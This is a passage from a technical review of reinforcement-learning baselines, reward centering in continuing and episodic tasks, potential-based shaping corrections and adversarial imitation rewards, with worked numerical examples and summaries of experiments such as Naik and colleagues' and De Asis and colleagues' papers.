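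If the responses have equal weight, subtracting the group mean cancels the penalties on any opening words they all share. But a wrong solution can contain a sound step worded slightly differently than in the correct solutions, and penalizing that step can also make similar steps in correct solutions less likely. Deng and colleagues' method uses the correct responses in each group to find tokens whose penalties have this effect, and reduces those penalties. It improved mathematics results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

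*ReLU to the Rescue* (Jesson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach in simulated robot control and video games. Its algorithm, VSOP, subtracts a critic's estimate of the state's value and then replaces every negative advantage with zero. Unlike a baseline, this replacement depends on the sampled action, so it changes the expected update.

Setting negative advantages to zero can favour risky actions. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. If the policy chooses each half the time, its average reward is 0.75. The safe action's advantage is always 0.25. The gamble's advantage is 9.25 when it wins and counts as zero when it loses, so it averages 0.05 × 9.25 ≈ 0.46. The update therefore favours the gamble, even though the gamble's average reward is only 0.5.

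Jesson and colleagues prove that keeping only positive advantages maximises a lower bound on the policy's value plus an additional term. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that the policy's gradients meet a mathematical condition. It also removes negative values from the true advantages, which average over luck. The gamble in the example has a true advantage of −0.25, so it would be correctly excluded. VSOP uses advantages estimated from sampled rewards, which luck can still affect.

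VSOP also limits how sharply the networks' outputs can change, and it makes the agent explore by randomly switching off parts of the networks. Jesson and colleagues report that it outperformed PPO and three other algorithms on robot-control tasks, and that it also outperformed PPO on varied video games. They credit the combination of changes, so these results don't show that discarding negative advantages would help on its own.

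### Limiting how often a reward can reinforce an action

Another proposal is to stop reinforcing an action once its reward is no longer a surprise. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn replace the state's value in the advantage with the predicted return of the action actually taken. For a task with one step, the effective reward becomes

reward − predicted reward for this action

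In their example, a language model completes "We had a" with "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. Both start at 50%, and the update adds each advantage directly to the sampled word's preference. The ordinary baseline is a single value, here equal to the previous reward. Whenever the model samples "wedding" right after sampling "party", the advantage of "wedding" is +0.5, so its preference can rise without limit.

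With separate predictions for "wedding" and "party" that start at 0, the first "wedding" raises its preference by 1 and the first "party" raises its preference by 0.5. Both predictions are then correct, so learning stops with "wedding" at 62%. The final policy is a softmax over the rewards instead of the policy with the highest average reward. This baseline breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled action.

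Adding a positive constant to both rewards doesn't change the final policy in this example, but it can greatly delay reaching it. If both rewards are 10 points higher and the model samples "wedding" first, that word's preference rises by 11. Its odds against "party" become about 60,000 to 1, so the model will typically need tens of thousands more samples before it samples "party" and corrects the imbalance.

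Turner and Einhorn tested the action-dependent baseline on a small transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting, and PPO learned it immediately. With the action-dependent baseline, the model usually alternated at first but then drifted toward a mixture of both moves, perhaps choosing them equally often. Results varied between trials and with implementation details. Turner and Einhorn also planned a comparison using larger language models on a text adventure game, but couldn't make it because the models didn't learn to play.

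Commenters on the proposal blamed the runaway preference on poor exploration. They attributed the swings in the value estimate to its constant learning rate and argued that these swings don't cause the policy to collapse onto one action. They also pointed out that always choosing the best action is often desirable, such as when the alternative could injure someone. A more common way to preserve variety is to add a reward for entropy or a penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes it easier to tell which policy the training favours.

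## Reward centering in problems that never end

A baseline changes how strongly an update reinforces each sampled action. Reward centering acts earlier, by changing the rewards from which the algorithm learns its values. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) proposed the method for continuing problems and tested it mostly with algorithms that choose actions by their learned values. They aim to maximize the long-run average reward per step, and they treat the discount factor as a setting of the algorithm, not part of the task.

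### The constant inside every value

In a continuing problem, the discounted value of a state s has three parts:

v(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + relative value of s + error term

Here r̄ is the policy's average reward per step. The first term is the discounted sum of a steady reward of r̄, which is the same for every state. The relative value measures how much more reward the agent collects after starting in s than it would by receiving r̄ at every step. The error term approaches zero as γ approaches 1. The decomposition goes back to David Blackwell's 1962 work and requires the long-run average reward to be the same from every starting state.

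Naik and colleagues illustrate it with a loop of three states, from A to B to C and back to A. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two give 0, so the average reward is 1.

| Values | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, γ = 0.8 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Standard, γ = 0.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Standard, γ = 0.99 | 101.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Centered, γ = 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
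| Centered, γ = 0.9 | 1.1 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Centered, γ = 0.99 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Relative value | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At γ = 0.9, for example, A's value of 11.07 is the sum of the constant (10), the relative value (1) and the error term (0.07). Subtracting the average reward from every reward removes the constant, so the values at γ = 0.99 drop from about 100 to about 1 or less.

Only the differences between values help an agent choose actions. At γ = 0.99, A and B differ by 2, so a 2% error in either value can hide the difference. The constant also takes a long time to learn when estimates start at zero. If the algorithm updates every state once per sweep, each sweep only multiplies the constant part of the error by γ. Reducing it a hundredfold takes about 460 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999.

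A neural network usually has a bias weight, an adjustable constant added to its output. Naik and colleagues don't expect this weight to speed up learning as much as reward centering does, because it has to be learned together with all the other weights. They also say that it settles at a value that depends on the network's other inputs and generally differs from r̄/(1 − γ).

Centering also cancels a constant added to the rewards. Adding c to every reward raises the standard values by c/(1 − γ), but it also raises the average reward by c, so the centered values stay the same. The added constant doesn't change the ranking of policies in a continuing problem, though it can in an episodic one.

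Naik and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, using reward centering to change the discount factor during training. An agent that has learned A's centered value of 1.07 at γ = 0.9 can estimate A's standard value at γ = 0.99 as 100 + 1.07 = 101.07, close to the correct 101.01. Without centering, the agent would have to raise its estimate from 11 to 101.

### Two ways to estimate the average reward

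Simple centering estimates the average with a running mean m, like Weaver and Tao's baseline, but lets a step size β take the place of 1/t:

m ← m + β(r − m)

Here r is the latest reward. The algorithm subtracts m from each reward before learning from it. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, which improves the value of each state using the estimated value of the next one, the centered update is

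δ = r − m + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s′ is the next state, α is the step size, and δ is the TD error, which is the gap between the old estimate of the state's value and the new evidence about it.

Value-based centering uses the same TD error to update the average:

m ← m + ηαδ

where η is a positive constant. If the values are right relative to each other but m is too low, the TD errors tend to be positive and push m up.

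Both methods have precursors among average-reward algorithms, which typically do not use a discount factor. The survey *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* identifies separate estimates of the average reward and the relative values as crucial to the convergence of several such algorithms. In *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) used the TD error to update the average-reward estimate and proved that their algorithms converge when trained on off-policy data. Value-based centering uses this update with discounted values.

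Off-policy learning requires the value-based method because a running average of the rewards estimates the average reward of the policy that collected the data, rather than the policy being evaluated. Naik and colleagues demonstrate the problem with seven states in a row. Stepping off the right end earns 7, stepping off the left end earns 1, and either step returns the agent to the middle. The policy they evaluate goes left or right with equal probability and earns an average of 0.25 per step.

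Suppose the data come from a policy that goes right 70% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.73. Weighting each reward by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities lowers this average only to 0.52. The ratio corrects how often each action appears in a given state, but states near the right end still appear too often. At γ = 0.99, an estimate of 0.52 leaves an offset of about −27 in every value, slightly larger in size than the +25 that centering was meant to remove.

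In the experiment, the running average did settle near 0.5. The error in the values fell, rose as the estimate climbed past 0.25, and then fell again. Value-based centering stayed much closer to the true average and learned more smoothly. When the data came from the policy under evaluation, the two methods did equally well. Both reduced the error much faster than TD learning without centering, but their final error was slightly higher because the estimate of the average kept changing.

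Value-based centering doesn't recover the average exactly. When each state and action has its own table entry and all estimates start at zero, every TD error changes one value and m together, so m always equals η times the sum of the learned values. If the policy visits all n combinations of state and action equally often, m settles at

ηn/(1 − γ + ηn) × r̄

For the three-state loop with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, centering removes a fraction 0.968 of the offset, leaving about 3 of the original 100. The remaining share shrinks in larger tasks. The general formula doesn't depend on how often each state appears in the data, so the method suits off-policy data. But equal visits are a special case, and Naik and colleagues call the general limit hard to interpret.

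### An access-control queue

Naik and colleagues then tested centering with Q-learning, which learns a value for every action in every state. Their agent took the action with the highest value 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Q-learning has no score and no policy gradient, so this experiment tests value learning alone.

In the access-control queue, jobs of four priorities arrive equally often, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a job earns a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on its priority, but occupies a server for a while. Rejecting it earns nothing. A good policy is to reject low-priority jobs when few servers are free.

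The experiment ran for 80,000 steps and 50 repetitions. The table gives the average size of the highest action value in the states visited near the end of training. Its third column multiplies the value without centering by 1 − γ:

| Discount factor γ | Value without centering | Multiplied by 1 − γ | Value with centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.78 | 2.39 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 12.95 | 2.59 | 0.17 |
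| 0.9 | 26.57 | 2.66 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 2.68 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 1.43 | 0.51 |

The values without centering follow the decomposition closely up to γ = 0.99. Over that range, the third column stays between 2.4 and 2.7, which is a plausible average reward per step. It drops to 1.4 at γ = 0.999, probably because those values were still increasing when training ended.

Without centering, the agent earned less at high discount factors, over a broad range of step sizes. With centering, it did at least as well as ordinary Q-learning at every discount factor, and its performance kept improving up to γ = 1 for many settings of η. The comparison of learning speeds was fair to ordinary Q-learning, which was run with its best step size, while the centered version used a fixed η that was not always the best one.

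Naik and colleagues also added a constant (−8, −4, 0, 4 or 8) to every reward and subtracted it when they reported the results. The choice of constant greatly changed how ordinary Q-learning behaved but made little difference to centered Q-learning.

The starting values probably explain part of this. All values begin at zero, which is far too low when every reward has 8 added to it. The first action the agent tries in a state therefore looks better than the untried one, and the agent keeps choosing it except when it acts at random. With −8 added, the tried action looks worse and the agent switches. This resembles the committal behaviour of a policy gradient with a low baseline, but it comes from the values and involves no score.

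The same pattern appeared in three other tasks: moving a puck to changing targets, balancing a pendulum and catching falling fruit. In the fruit task, ordinary Q-learning did well even at high discount factors, so centering helped little. Centering showed an advantage there when Naik and colleagues added a constant such as −2 to every reward.

### Why an exact critic makes centering redundant

Actor-critic methods, such as PPO, train a policy (the actor) alongside a critic. The actor's update weights each score by an estimate of the advantage, which is the action's value minus the state's value. Both values contain the constant r̄/(1 − γ), so it cancels in the subtraction, and the true advantages are the same with and without centering.

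The cancellation also holds for each individual sample if the critic is exact. Centering lowers the reward by r̄ and both state values by r̄/(1 − γ), so the TD error changes by

−r̄ − γ r̄/(1 − γ) + r̄/(1 − γ) = −r̄ + r̄ = 0

An actor with an exact critic therefore receives the same updates, with the same variance, whether or not the trainer centers the rewards. Any benefit from centering must come from making the critic easier to learn.

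Suppose the average reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic has learned the relative values but not yet the constant of 100. The table shows how large the average advantage is for an actor that uses the TD error, and for one that subtracts the critic's value from the full return:

| Constant learned so far | Average TD error | Average return minus value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +100 |
| 50 | +0.5 | +50 |
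| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Until the critic learns the constant that a positive average reward adds to the values, most updates can reinforce whatever the actor did. With on-policy samples, the critic's constant error acts like a constant baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it adds noise and can mislead learning in finite samples. If the trainer centers the rewards accurately, that constant is zero, which is near where a new critic usually starts.

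A critic's errors can also differ from state to state, and then they do cause statistical bias. If a critic overestimates one next state by 2 and underestimates another by 2, the action leading to the first looks almost 4 points better than it should compared with the action leading to the second. Errors of this size are much more likely when the values are near 100 than when they are near 1.

Centering makes discount factors close to 1 easier to use, which can reduce the mismatch between discounted training and the goal of maximizing long-run average reward. It doesn't change which policy is best at a given discount factor.

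Plain REINFORCE has no critic, and subtracting r̄ from every reward lowers every discounted return by r̄/(1 − γ), so centering is a constant baseline. Eligibility traces are running totals of past scores that let each new reward update earlier actions. Naik and colleagues expected centering to improve REINFORCE with these traces but had not tested this. Weaver and Tao ran nearly that test and found that a running mean made learning more reliable.

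### From small tasks to simulated robots

An appendix to *Reward Centering* reports preliminary runs with PPO on six simulated robot tasks, which Naik and colleagues had converted to continuing problems. Across 10 runs per task, value-based centering slightly improved performance on all six, most clearly on Humanoid, where a human-shaped robot learns to walk. The step size for the average reward ranged from 0.00002 to 0.01 across tasks, and the researchers said a careful study would take more time.

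Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran a larger study, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, on 15 robot tasks and six Atari games. Five robot tasks had no resets, five returned the robot to a starting position after it fell or flipped, and five let the agent decide when to reset. The games reset when the agent lost all its lives. The agent treated every reset as an ordinary step, so the stream of rewards never ended.

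Besides PPO, they tested DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and three actor-critic algorithms called DDPG, TD3 and SAC. In the robot tasks, these three adjust the actor by following the slope of the critic's value with respect to the action. This update has no reward-weighted score, so there is nothing to subtract a baseline from, but a more accurate critic can still help.

The table summarises the gains from value-based centering. A gain of 100% means that centering doubled the agent's lead over a random policy, measured by average reward over all of training.

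| Algorithm | Tasks | Mean gain | Median gain | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 15 robot tasks | 51.2% | 10.2% | 0.0% to 377.3% |
| TD3 | 15 robot tasks | 21.9% | 10.7% | −0.5% to 110.0% |
| SAC | 15 robot tasks | 158.1% | 3.1% | −7.0% to 2,272.9% |
| PPO | 15 robot tasks | 8.5% | 3.8% | 0.8% to 31.3% |
| DQN | 6 Atari games | 10.8% | 10.1% | −2.0% to 25.6% |
| SAC | 6 Atari games | 22.3% | 14.0% | 3.7% to 55.9% |
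| PPO | 6 Atari games | 19.5% | 13.4% | −13.7% to 77.7% |

SAC's mean gain on the robot tasks comes almost entirely from one of them, a swimming robot without resets. Leaving that task out reduces the mean from 158% to 7%.

On some tasks centering made almost no difference. The gain on Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, was below 1% for all four algorithms. With centering, SAC did 7.0% worse on a task where a humanoid has to stand up, PPO did 13.7% worse on the game *Seaquest*, and DQN did 2.0% worse on *Breakout*. Wan and colleagues conclude that centering improved or maintained performance everywhere, so they don't treat these losses as real declines.

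The smaller gains also call for caution. Each comparison was between the best centered result and the best ordinary one for a given algorithm and task. The centered versions had more settings to choose from, with five step sizes for the average reward and an additional discount factor of 1, and picking the best of more attempts can produce a small gain by chance.

Among the tasks with automatic resets, centering helped most on Humanoid, where gains ranged from 12.7% for PPO to 110.0% for TD3. Even a random policy earns about 4.6 per step on this task, which adds a constant of about 460 to the values at γ = 0.99. Without centering, a critic that starts near zero has to learn this large offset, which may be why centering helps so much there.

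Centering made the clearest difference when 100 was added to every reward. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, this shift cut PPO's final margin over a random policy by 69.5% without centering but raised it by 3.6% with centering. On Humanoid, DDPG without centering ended up worse than a random policy, while DDPG with centering lost only 3.4% of its margin.

The PPO result suggests that the critic is the main source of the problem. These runs normalised the advantages, which ordinarily includes subtracting their mean before the actor uses them. This gave the actor some protection against a constant offset, but performance still collapsed.

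The results for high discount factors are more mixed than they were in the queue. When Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 on Humanoid with automatic resets, DDPG without centering lost 74.8% of its advantage over a random policy, while DDPG with centering lost 2.6%. But on the standing-up task, SAC lost about half of its advantage either way (55.6% without centering and 50.5% with it). No algorithm solved that task reliably even at 0.99, and a longer horizon may have made it harder. Centering removes the constant from the values, but predicting the distant effects of an action remains difficult.

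### Does the estimate of the average matter?

Wan and colleagues also compared value-based centering with two alternatives. One was the running average. The other subtracted the mean learned value of a fixed set of states and actions, known as reference states. These are the mean gains on the 15 robot tasks:

| Algorithm | Value-based | Running average | Reference states |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51.2% | 16.8% | 24.2% |
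| TD3 | 21.9% | 14.8% | 15.5% |
| SAC | 158.1% | 91.7% | 228.3% |
| PPO | 8.5% | 5.1% | −1.7% |

Value-based centering did best overall. Centering with reference states came out ahead for SAC, but that lead again comes from the swimming robot. On Atari, it lowered DQN's performance by 38% on *Pong* and 31% on *Breakout*.

The running average worked better for off-policy algorithms than the theory suggested. DDPG, TD3 and SAC learn from stored experience, but the running average follows the rewards the agent collects with its current policy plus some random exploration. Naik and colleagues had noted that simple centering can work well when the policy collecting the data and the policy being learned are similar, as they are here.

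Value-based centering has a weakness of its own in neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) traces it to the TD error. In a table, the change in the stored value equals the step size times the TD error. In a network, one update changes the values of many states at once, and the two quantities can differ. Even in a linear model that learns from one sample at a time, the change in value is the step size times the TD error times the squared length of the input's feature vector. If that squared length is 4, the value changes four times as much as it would in a table.

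This breaks the link that keeps the estimated average consistent with the learned values. Rojas and Lee therefore update the average using the actual change in the network's predictions, divided by the step size. They first tested this on *Breakout* with an average-reward version of Q-learning that has no discount factor. The ordinary TD error could make the estimated average diverge, and their version was more stable. They then tested value-based centering with a discount factor on *Pong*. The ordinary update was stable there, but theirs earned more reward over eight runs.

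### When rewards are rare

None of these studies isolates the effect of a dense reward competing with a sparse one. In the queue, jobs of all four priorities arrive equally often. The shift experiments add the same constant to every step, whatever the agent does, but how often an agent earns a dense reward depends on its policy. Centering removes the constant completely but preserves the differences in reward between policies.

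Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, tested a sparse reward on its own. They combined SAC with simple centering, treated resets as ordinary steps, and changed the rewards of several walking robots to suit continuing problems. On standard robot tasks, this version performed about as well as ordinary episodic SAC and was less sensitive to the discount factor, particularly near 1. Because they made several changes together, the comparison can't show how much centering contributed.

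They then gave a robot arm a reward of 100 each time it reached a target and nothing otherwise. The agent learned the task when the arm was returned to its starting position every 50 steps. Without these resets, most of the 10 runs failed or learned much more slowly, even though the algorithm still centered the rewards. The arm often stopped moving or stayed at the limit of its joint for long periods.

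Farrahi and Mahmood attribute the failures to poor exploration. Until the arm first reaches a target, every reward and the estimated average are zero, so centering changes nothing. Two other changes restored the lost performance in simulation. One normalised the signals inside the critic network, and the other made the policy more random whenever the average reward stopped rising.

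## When subtracting the mean changes an episodic task

Wan and colleagues treated every reset as an ordinary step, so the rewards in their tasks never stopped. In an episodic task the rewards stop when the episode ends, so subtracting a constant from each reward takes more away from a long episode than from a short one. If T steps remain, subtracting c from every reward lowers the discounted return by

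c (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, this comes to 9.6 for 10 remaining steps, 63 for 100, and 100 for an episode that never ends. If every policy takes the same number of steps, as in a game with a fixed number of moves, the constant makes no difference. But if the policy controls the episode's length, subtracting the mean reward can change which policy is best. More samples cannot correct this bias, because it comes from a changed objective.

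### Why a constant affects the choice to finish

Naik and colleagues caution that reward centering doesn't apply directly to episodic problems. Their example is a gridworld that gives a reward of −1 on every step until the agent reaches a goal. On a 10-by-10 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, the shortest route takes 18 steps, so its undiscounted return is −18, while a 30-step route returns −30. The average reward per step is −1 whatever the agent does, so centering turns every reward into 0. Both routes then return 0, as does wandering forever, so the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal.

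Positive rewards can discourage an agent from finishing an episode. If every step gives a positive reward and reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent receives no more rewards after it finishes, so a large enough reward per step makes it best to avoid the goal. Subtracting too much also causes problems. Suppose a walking robot receives 1 for each step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. Subtracting 1 leaves it no reason to stay upright. If the estimated average is slightly too high, at 1.1, each step gives a reward of −0.1 and the best policy is to fall immediately.

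Subtracting a baseline from the return avoids this problem because the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled action. Subtracting c from every reward lowers the return by an amount that depends on T, which the sampled action can change. Naik and colleagues consider the return baseline the closest counterpart to centering in episodic problems, though not a very close one, since the baseline can differ from state to state. Subtracting a constant also causes no problem when an assistant earns a single reward for each complete answer, but subtracting it for every token would penalise long answers.

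### A goal worth 5 against 0.1 per step

Suppose an agent earns 0.1 on every step and can reach a goal worth 5 on step 20, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99. If the agent never finishes, its return is 0.1/0.01 = 10. If it finishes, the 20 small rewards add up to 1.82 and the goal adds 5 × 0.99¹⁹ = 4.13, for a total of 5.95.

Collecting the dense reward therefore scores higher than reaching the goal under the objective itself. An exact policy gradient would lead the agent away from the goal, and no baseline would change that. One step before the goal, the agent can finish for a return of 5.1 or avoid the goal forever for a return of 10. Finishing would be better only if the goal were worth more than 9.9.

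Subtracting 0.1 from every reward reverses the preference. Never finishing is now worth 0 and finishing is worth 4.13. Subtracting any constant above about 0.05 also reverses it.

This result depends on the average reward, which changes with the policy. While the agent avoids the goal, the average is 0.1 per step. If the agent repeatedly finishes in 20 steps, the average is 7/20 = 0.35. Subtracting 0.35 changes the reward for each ordinary step to −0.25 and lowers the return for finishing to −0.42. If the agent could also quit on the first step, quitting would return −0.25 and become the better choice. Before the subtraction, quitting would have returned 0.1 and finishing 5.95.

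### Charging the final step

In *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) correct centering so that it keeps the original ranking of policies. They derive the correction from potential-based shaping, which adds guiding rewards without changing which policy is best.

Without such a rule, guiding rewards often produce unintended behavior. In a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives an example where each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for moving toward the goal raises the reward for a forward step to 2, but a backward step still gives −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. Klassen also quotes an account of a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle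 was rewarded for driving toward a goal but not penalized for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The safe alternative comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, so a backward step now loses 3 as well. The round trip costs 2, as it did before any shaping.

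Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. The discounted total is

γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

If the final state's potential is zero, shaping changes the return only by −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every policy. Otherwise, the change can also depend on where and when the episode ends. For example, the dense reward in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) can change the best policy because its final potential varies, even though its total is bounded at any episode length.

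De Asis and colleagues give every nonterminal state the same potential, b/(1 − γ), where b is the amount to subtract from each reward. On an ordinary step, the shaping term is then

γb/(1 − γ) − b/(1 − γ) = −b

which is reward centering. The final step leads to a state with zero potential, so its shaping term is −b/(1 − γ). In the example with the goal on step 20, this means subtracting 10 from the last reward instead of 0.1:

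| Rewards | Never finishing | Finishing on step 20 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5.95 | Never finishing |
| 0.1 subtracted on every step | 0 | 4.13 | Finishing |
| 0.1 subtracted, final step charged 10 | 0 | −4.05 | Never finishing |

Both returns in the last row are exactly 10 below the original ones. If the agent stayed in the terminal state forever and received zero reward at each step, centering would subtract b from each of those zeros. The charge is the discounted sum of the subtractions from the final step onward.

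The correction therefore preserves the original preference, even if the designer didn't want it. If reaching the goal matters more than collecting 0.1 per step, the designer has to change the rewards.

The same correction restores the agent's incentive to reach the goal in the gridworld with −1 per step. With γ = 0.9 and b = −1, the reward is 0 for each ordinary step and −1 + 10 = 9 for the final step. Because of discounting, the 9 is worth more the sooner the agent receives it, so shorter routes are better again.

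With an exact critic, subtracting b/(1 − γ) from the final reward leaves the actor's TD error unchanged, because the value of the state the agent is leaving falls by the same amount. If the critic's values have fallen by 10 but the trainer subtracts only 0.1 from the final reward, reaching the goal looks 9.9 points better than it is. Programs usually set the value after termination to zero, whereas De Asis and colleagues set it to −b/(1 − γ). As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a learned potential doesn't automatically become zero at the end of an episode, so the programmer has to impose that condition.

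The correction can still mislead an agent early in training. When b is negative, the final penalty becomes a bonus for every ending, including a crash. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes this side effect in another shaping method, where entering even a bad terminal state earns a positive reward. The ranking of complete policies stays correct, but an agent that hasn't yet found the better ending may overvalue the one it has found.

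### Episodes without discounting

The amount subtracted at the final step, b/(1 − γ), is undefined when γ = 1, a common choice for episodic tasks. De Asis and colleagues therefore use a potential of b instead. Their method subtracts (1 − γ)b from each reward before the last and b from the last reward, so when γ = 1 only the last reward changes.

Here b is on the scale of a complete return. In the −1 gridworld, setting b to −20 adds 20 at the end of the episode. The return of the 18-step route changes from −18 to +2, and that of the 30-step route from −30 to −10, so the difference is still 12. This assumes every episode ends, so that every policy receives this adjustment.

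Removing the discount doesn't fix the poorly specified task either. The agent earns 7 in total if it takes the goal on step 20, and 107 if it waits another 1,000 steps. Subtracting the same b from both totals leaves the incentive to wait.

The shaping argument assumes a fixed potential, but in practice b changes during training. De Asis and colleagues address this by showing that b acts as a single adjustable constant, with its own step size, added to every nonterminal value. A DQN, by contrast, usually has a separate bias weight for each action. The paper also proves that when a linear model learns the values of a fixed policy, b and the values converge to a unique solution, with or without discounting.

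The proof requires that the model cannot already represent the shared constant by itself. A table with an entry for every state violates this condition. Raising b and lowering all the entries to match gives the same predictions, so the split between them isn't unique. The theorem also doesn't cover Q-learning or an actor that changes its policy, which are the algorithms in the experiments.

### Experiments with a corrected final step

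De Asis and colleagues first compared Q-learning with and without corrected centering on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent started in one corner, and the episode ended when it reached the opposite corner. One version of the task gave a reward of −1 per step, and the other gave 0 on every step except the last, which gave 1. The discount factor γ was 0.9, the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, and the results were averaged over 100 runs.

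Centering substantially increased the rate of completed episodes when the reward was −1 per step, but made little difference with the sparse reward. De Asis and colleagues expected this because the values vary more between states in the −1 version. Under the best policy, they range from −8.5 at the start to −1 beside the goal, compared with 0.17 to 1 in the sparse version.

The gradual change in b probably matters too, because differences in value can't fully explain the results. If b were −1 from the beginning, the corrected −1 grid would be the sparse grid with its final reward multiplied by nine, and Q-learning that starts with all values at zero would behave the same way in both at equal step sizes. Yet both algorithms did worse in the sparse grid. If b starts near zero, the −1 rewards encourage exploration at first, as the negative shift did in the access-control queue.

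Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* supports this reading. It proves that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one whose action values start at the potentials. Corrected centering with a fixed b therefore only changes the starting values, and those affect which actions the agent tries. The equivalence isn't exact while b is changing, and the experiment can't separate the effect of easier value learning from that of different exploration.

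The centered version also had the advantage of more tuning. De Asis and colleagues tried 10 step sizes for ordinary Q-learning, but for the centered version they tried each of those 10 with nine values of η, the relative step size for b. The best η was 0.001 in the −1 grid and 0.0001 in the sparse grid, where it was the lowest value they tried and the closest to no centering.

They then tested streaming reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from each step once and stores no past experience. The comparison included PopArt, which normalises the network's outputs by their mean and scale. Each result averaged 30 runs, with γ = 0.99:

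| Tasks | Algorithm | Effect of corrected centering |
|---|---|---|
| Five simplified Atari games | Streaming Q-learning | Improved four; little change on *Breakout* |
| Five simulated robots | Streaming actor-critic | Clearly improved Ant and HalfCheetah; no worse on the other three |
| Reaching a target, −1 per step, two target sizes | Streaming actor-critic | Improved both |

PopArt gave inconsistent results on the games and no statistically significant improvement on the five robots. For centering, De Asis and colleagues tried six values of η from 0.01 to 1,000 on each task and reported the best. Reporting only the best value favours centering, as it did in Wan and colleagues' study. It also makes it less impressive that centering never did worse, because a small enough η has almost no effect.

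The streaming tests compared corrected centering with ordinary learning and PopArt, but not with centering that omits the correction at the end of an episode. They show that centering can help in episodic tasks, but not how much harm omitting the correction would do. The gain on HalfCheetah is especially weak evidence about the correction, because its episodes end only at a time limit.

### Learned rewards with the wrong sign

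An agent can learn a surprising amount from a constant reward when it controls the episode's length. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied this in adversarial imitation learning, where a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns a reward for moves that look like the expert's.

If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a move came from the expert, two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. The first encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and the second encourages it to end the episode early, whatever the expert did.

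Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-state example. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent moves to the second state, returns to the first, then moves to the second again and on to the goal. The move from the first state to the second makes up half of both agents' moves, so D is 1/2 and the reward is about 0.30. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the other agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48. The move back to the first state earns 0.

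With γ = 0.99, the direct route returns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The discriminator correctly classifies the backward move as one the expert never makes, but the reward for the extra forward move more than makes up for it.

They also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a discriminator that had learned nothing and always gave a probability of 0.5. The agent saw no expert demonstrations and received the same positive reward on every step. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Subtracting the average would make this reward zero on every step, leaving the agent nothing to learn from.

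The same positive reward failed when the aim was to finish quickly. In two tasks, a robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another in as few steps as possible. Without special treatment of the terminal state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

Another common reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but this doesn't solve the problem. An untrained agent is easy to distinguish from the expert, so most early rewards are negative, and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

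Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. If that reward is u, the final step's total becomes

final reward + γu/(1 − γ)

Setting u to −b, together with the usual subtraction of b on the final step, gives the same adjustment as De Asis and colleagues' correction. But demonstrations determine u, so the method can learn whether the expert wanted to finish. With this change, the agent quickly learned both robot-arm tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues found the formula much less stable in practice than adding the terminal state to the training data as a state that leads back to itself.

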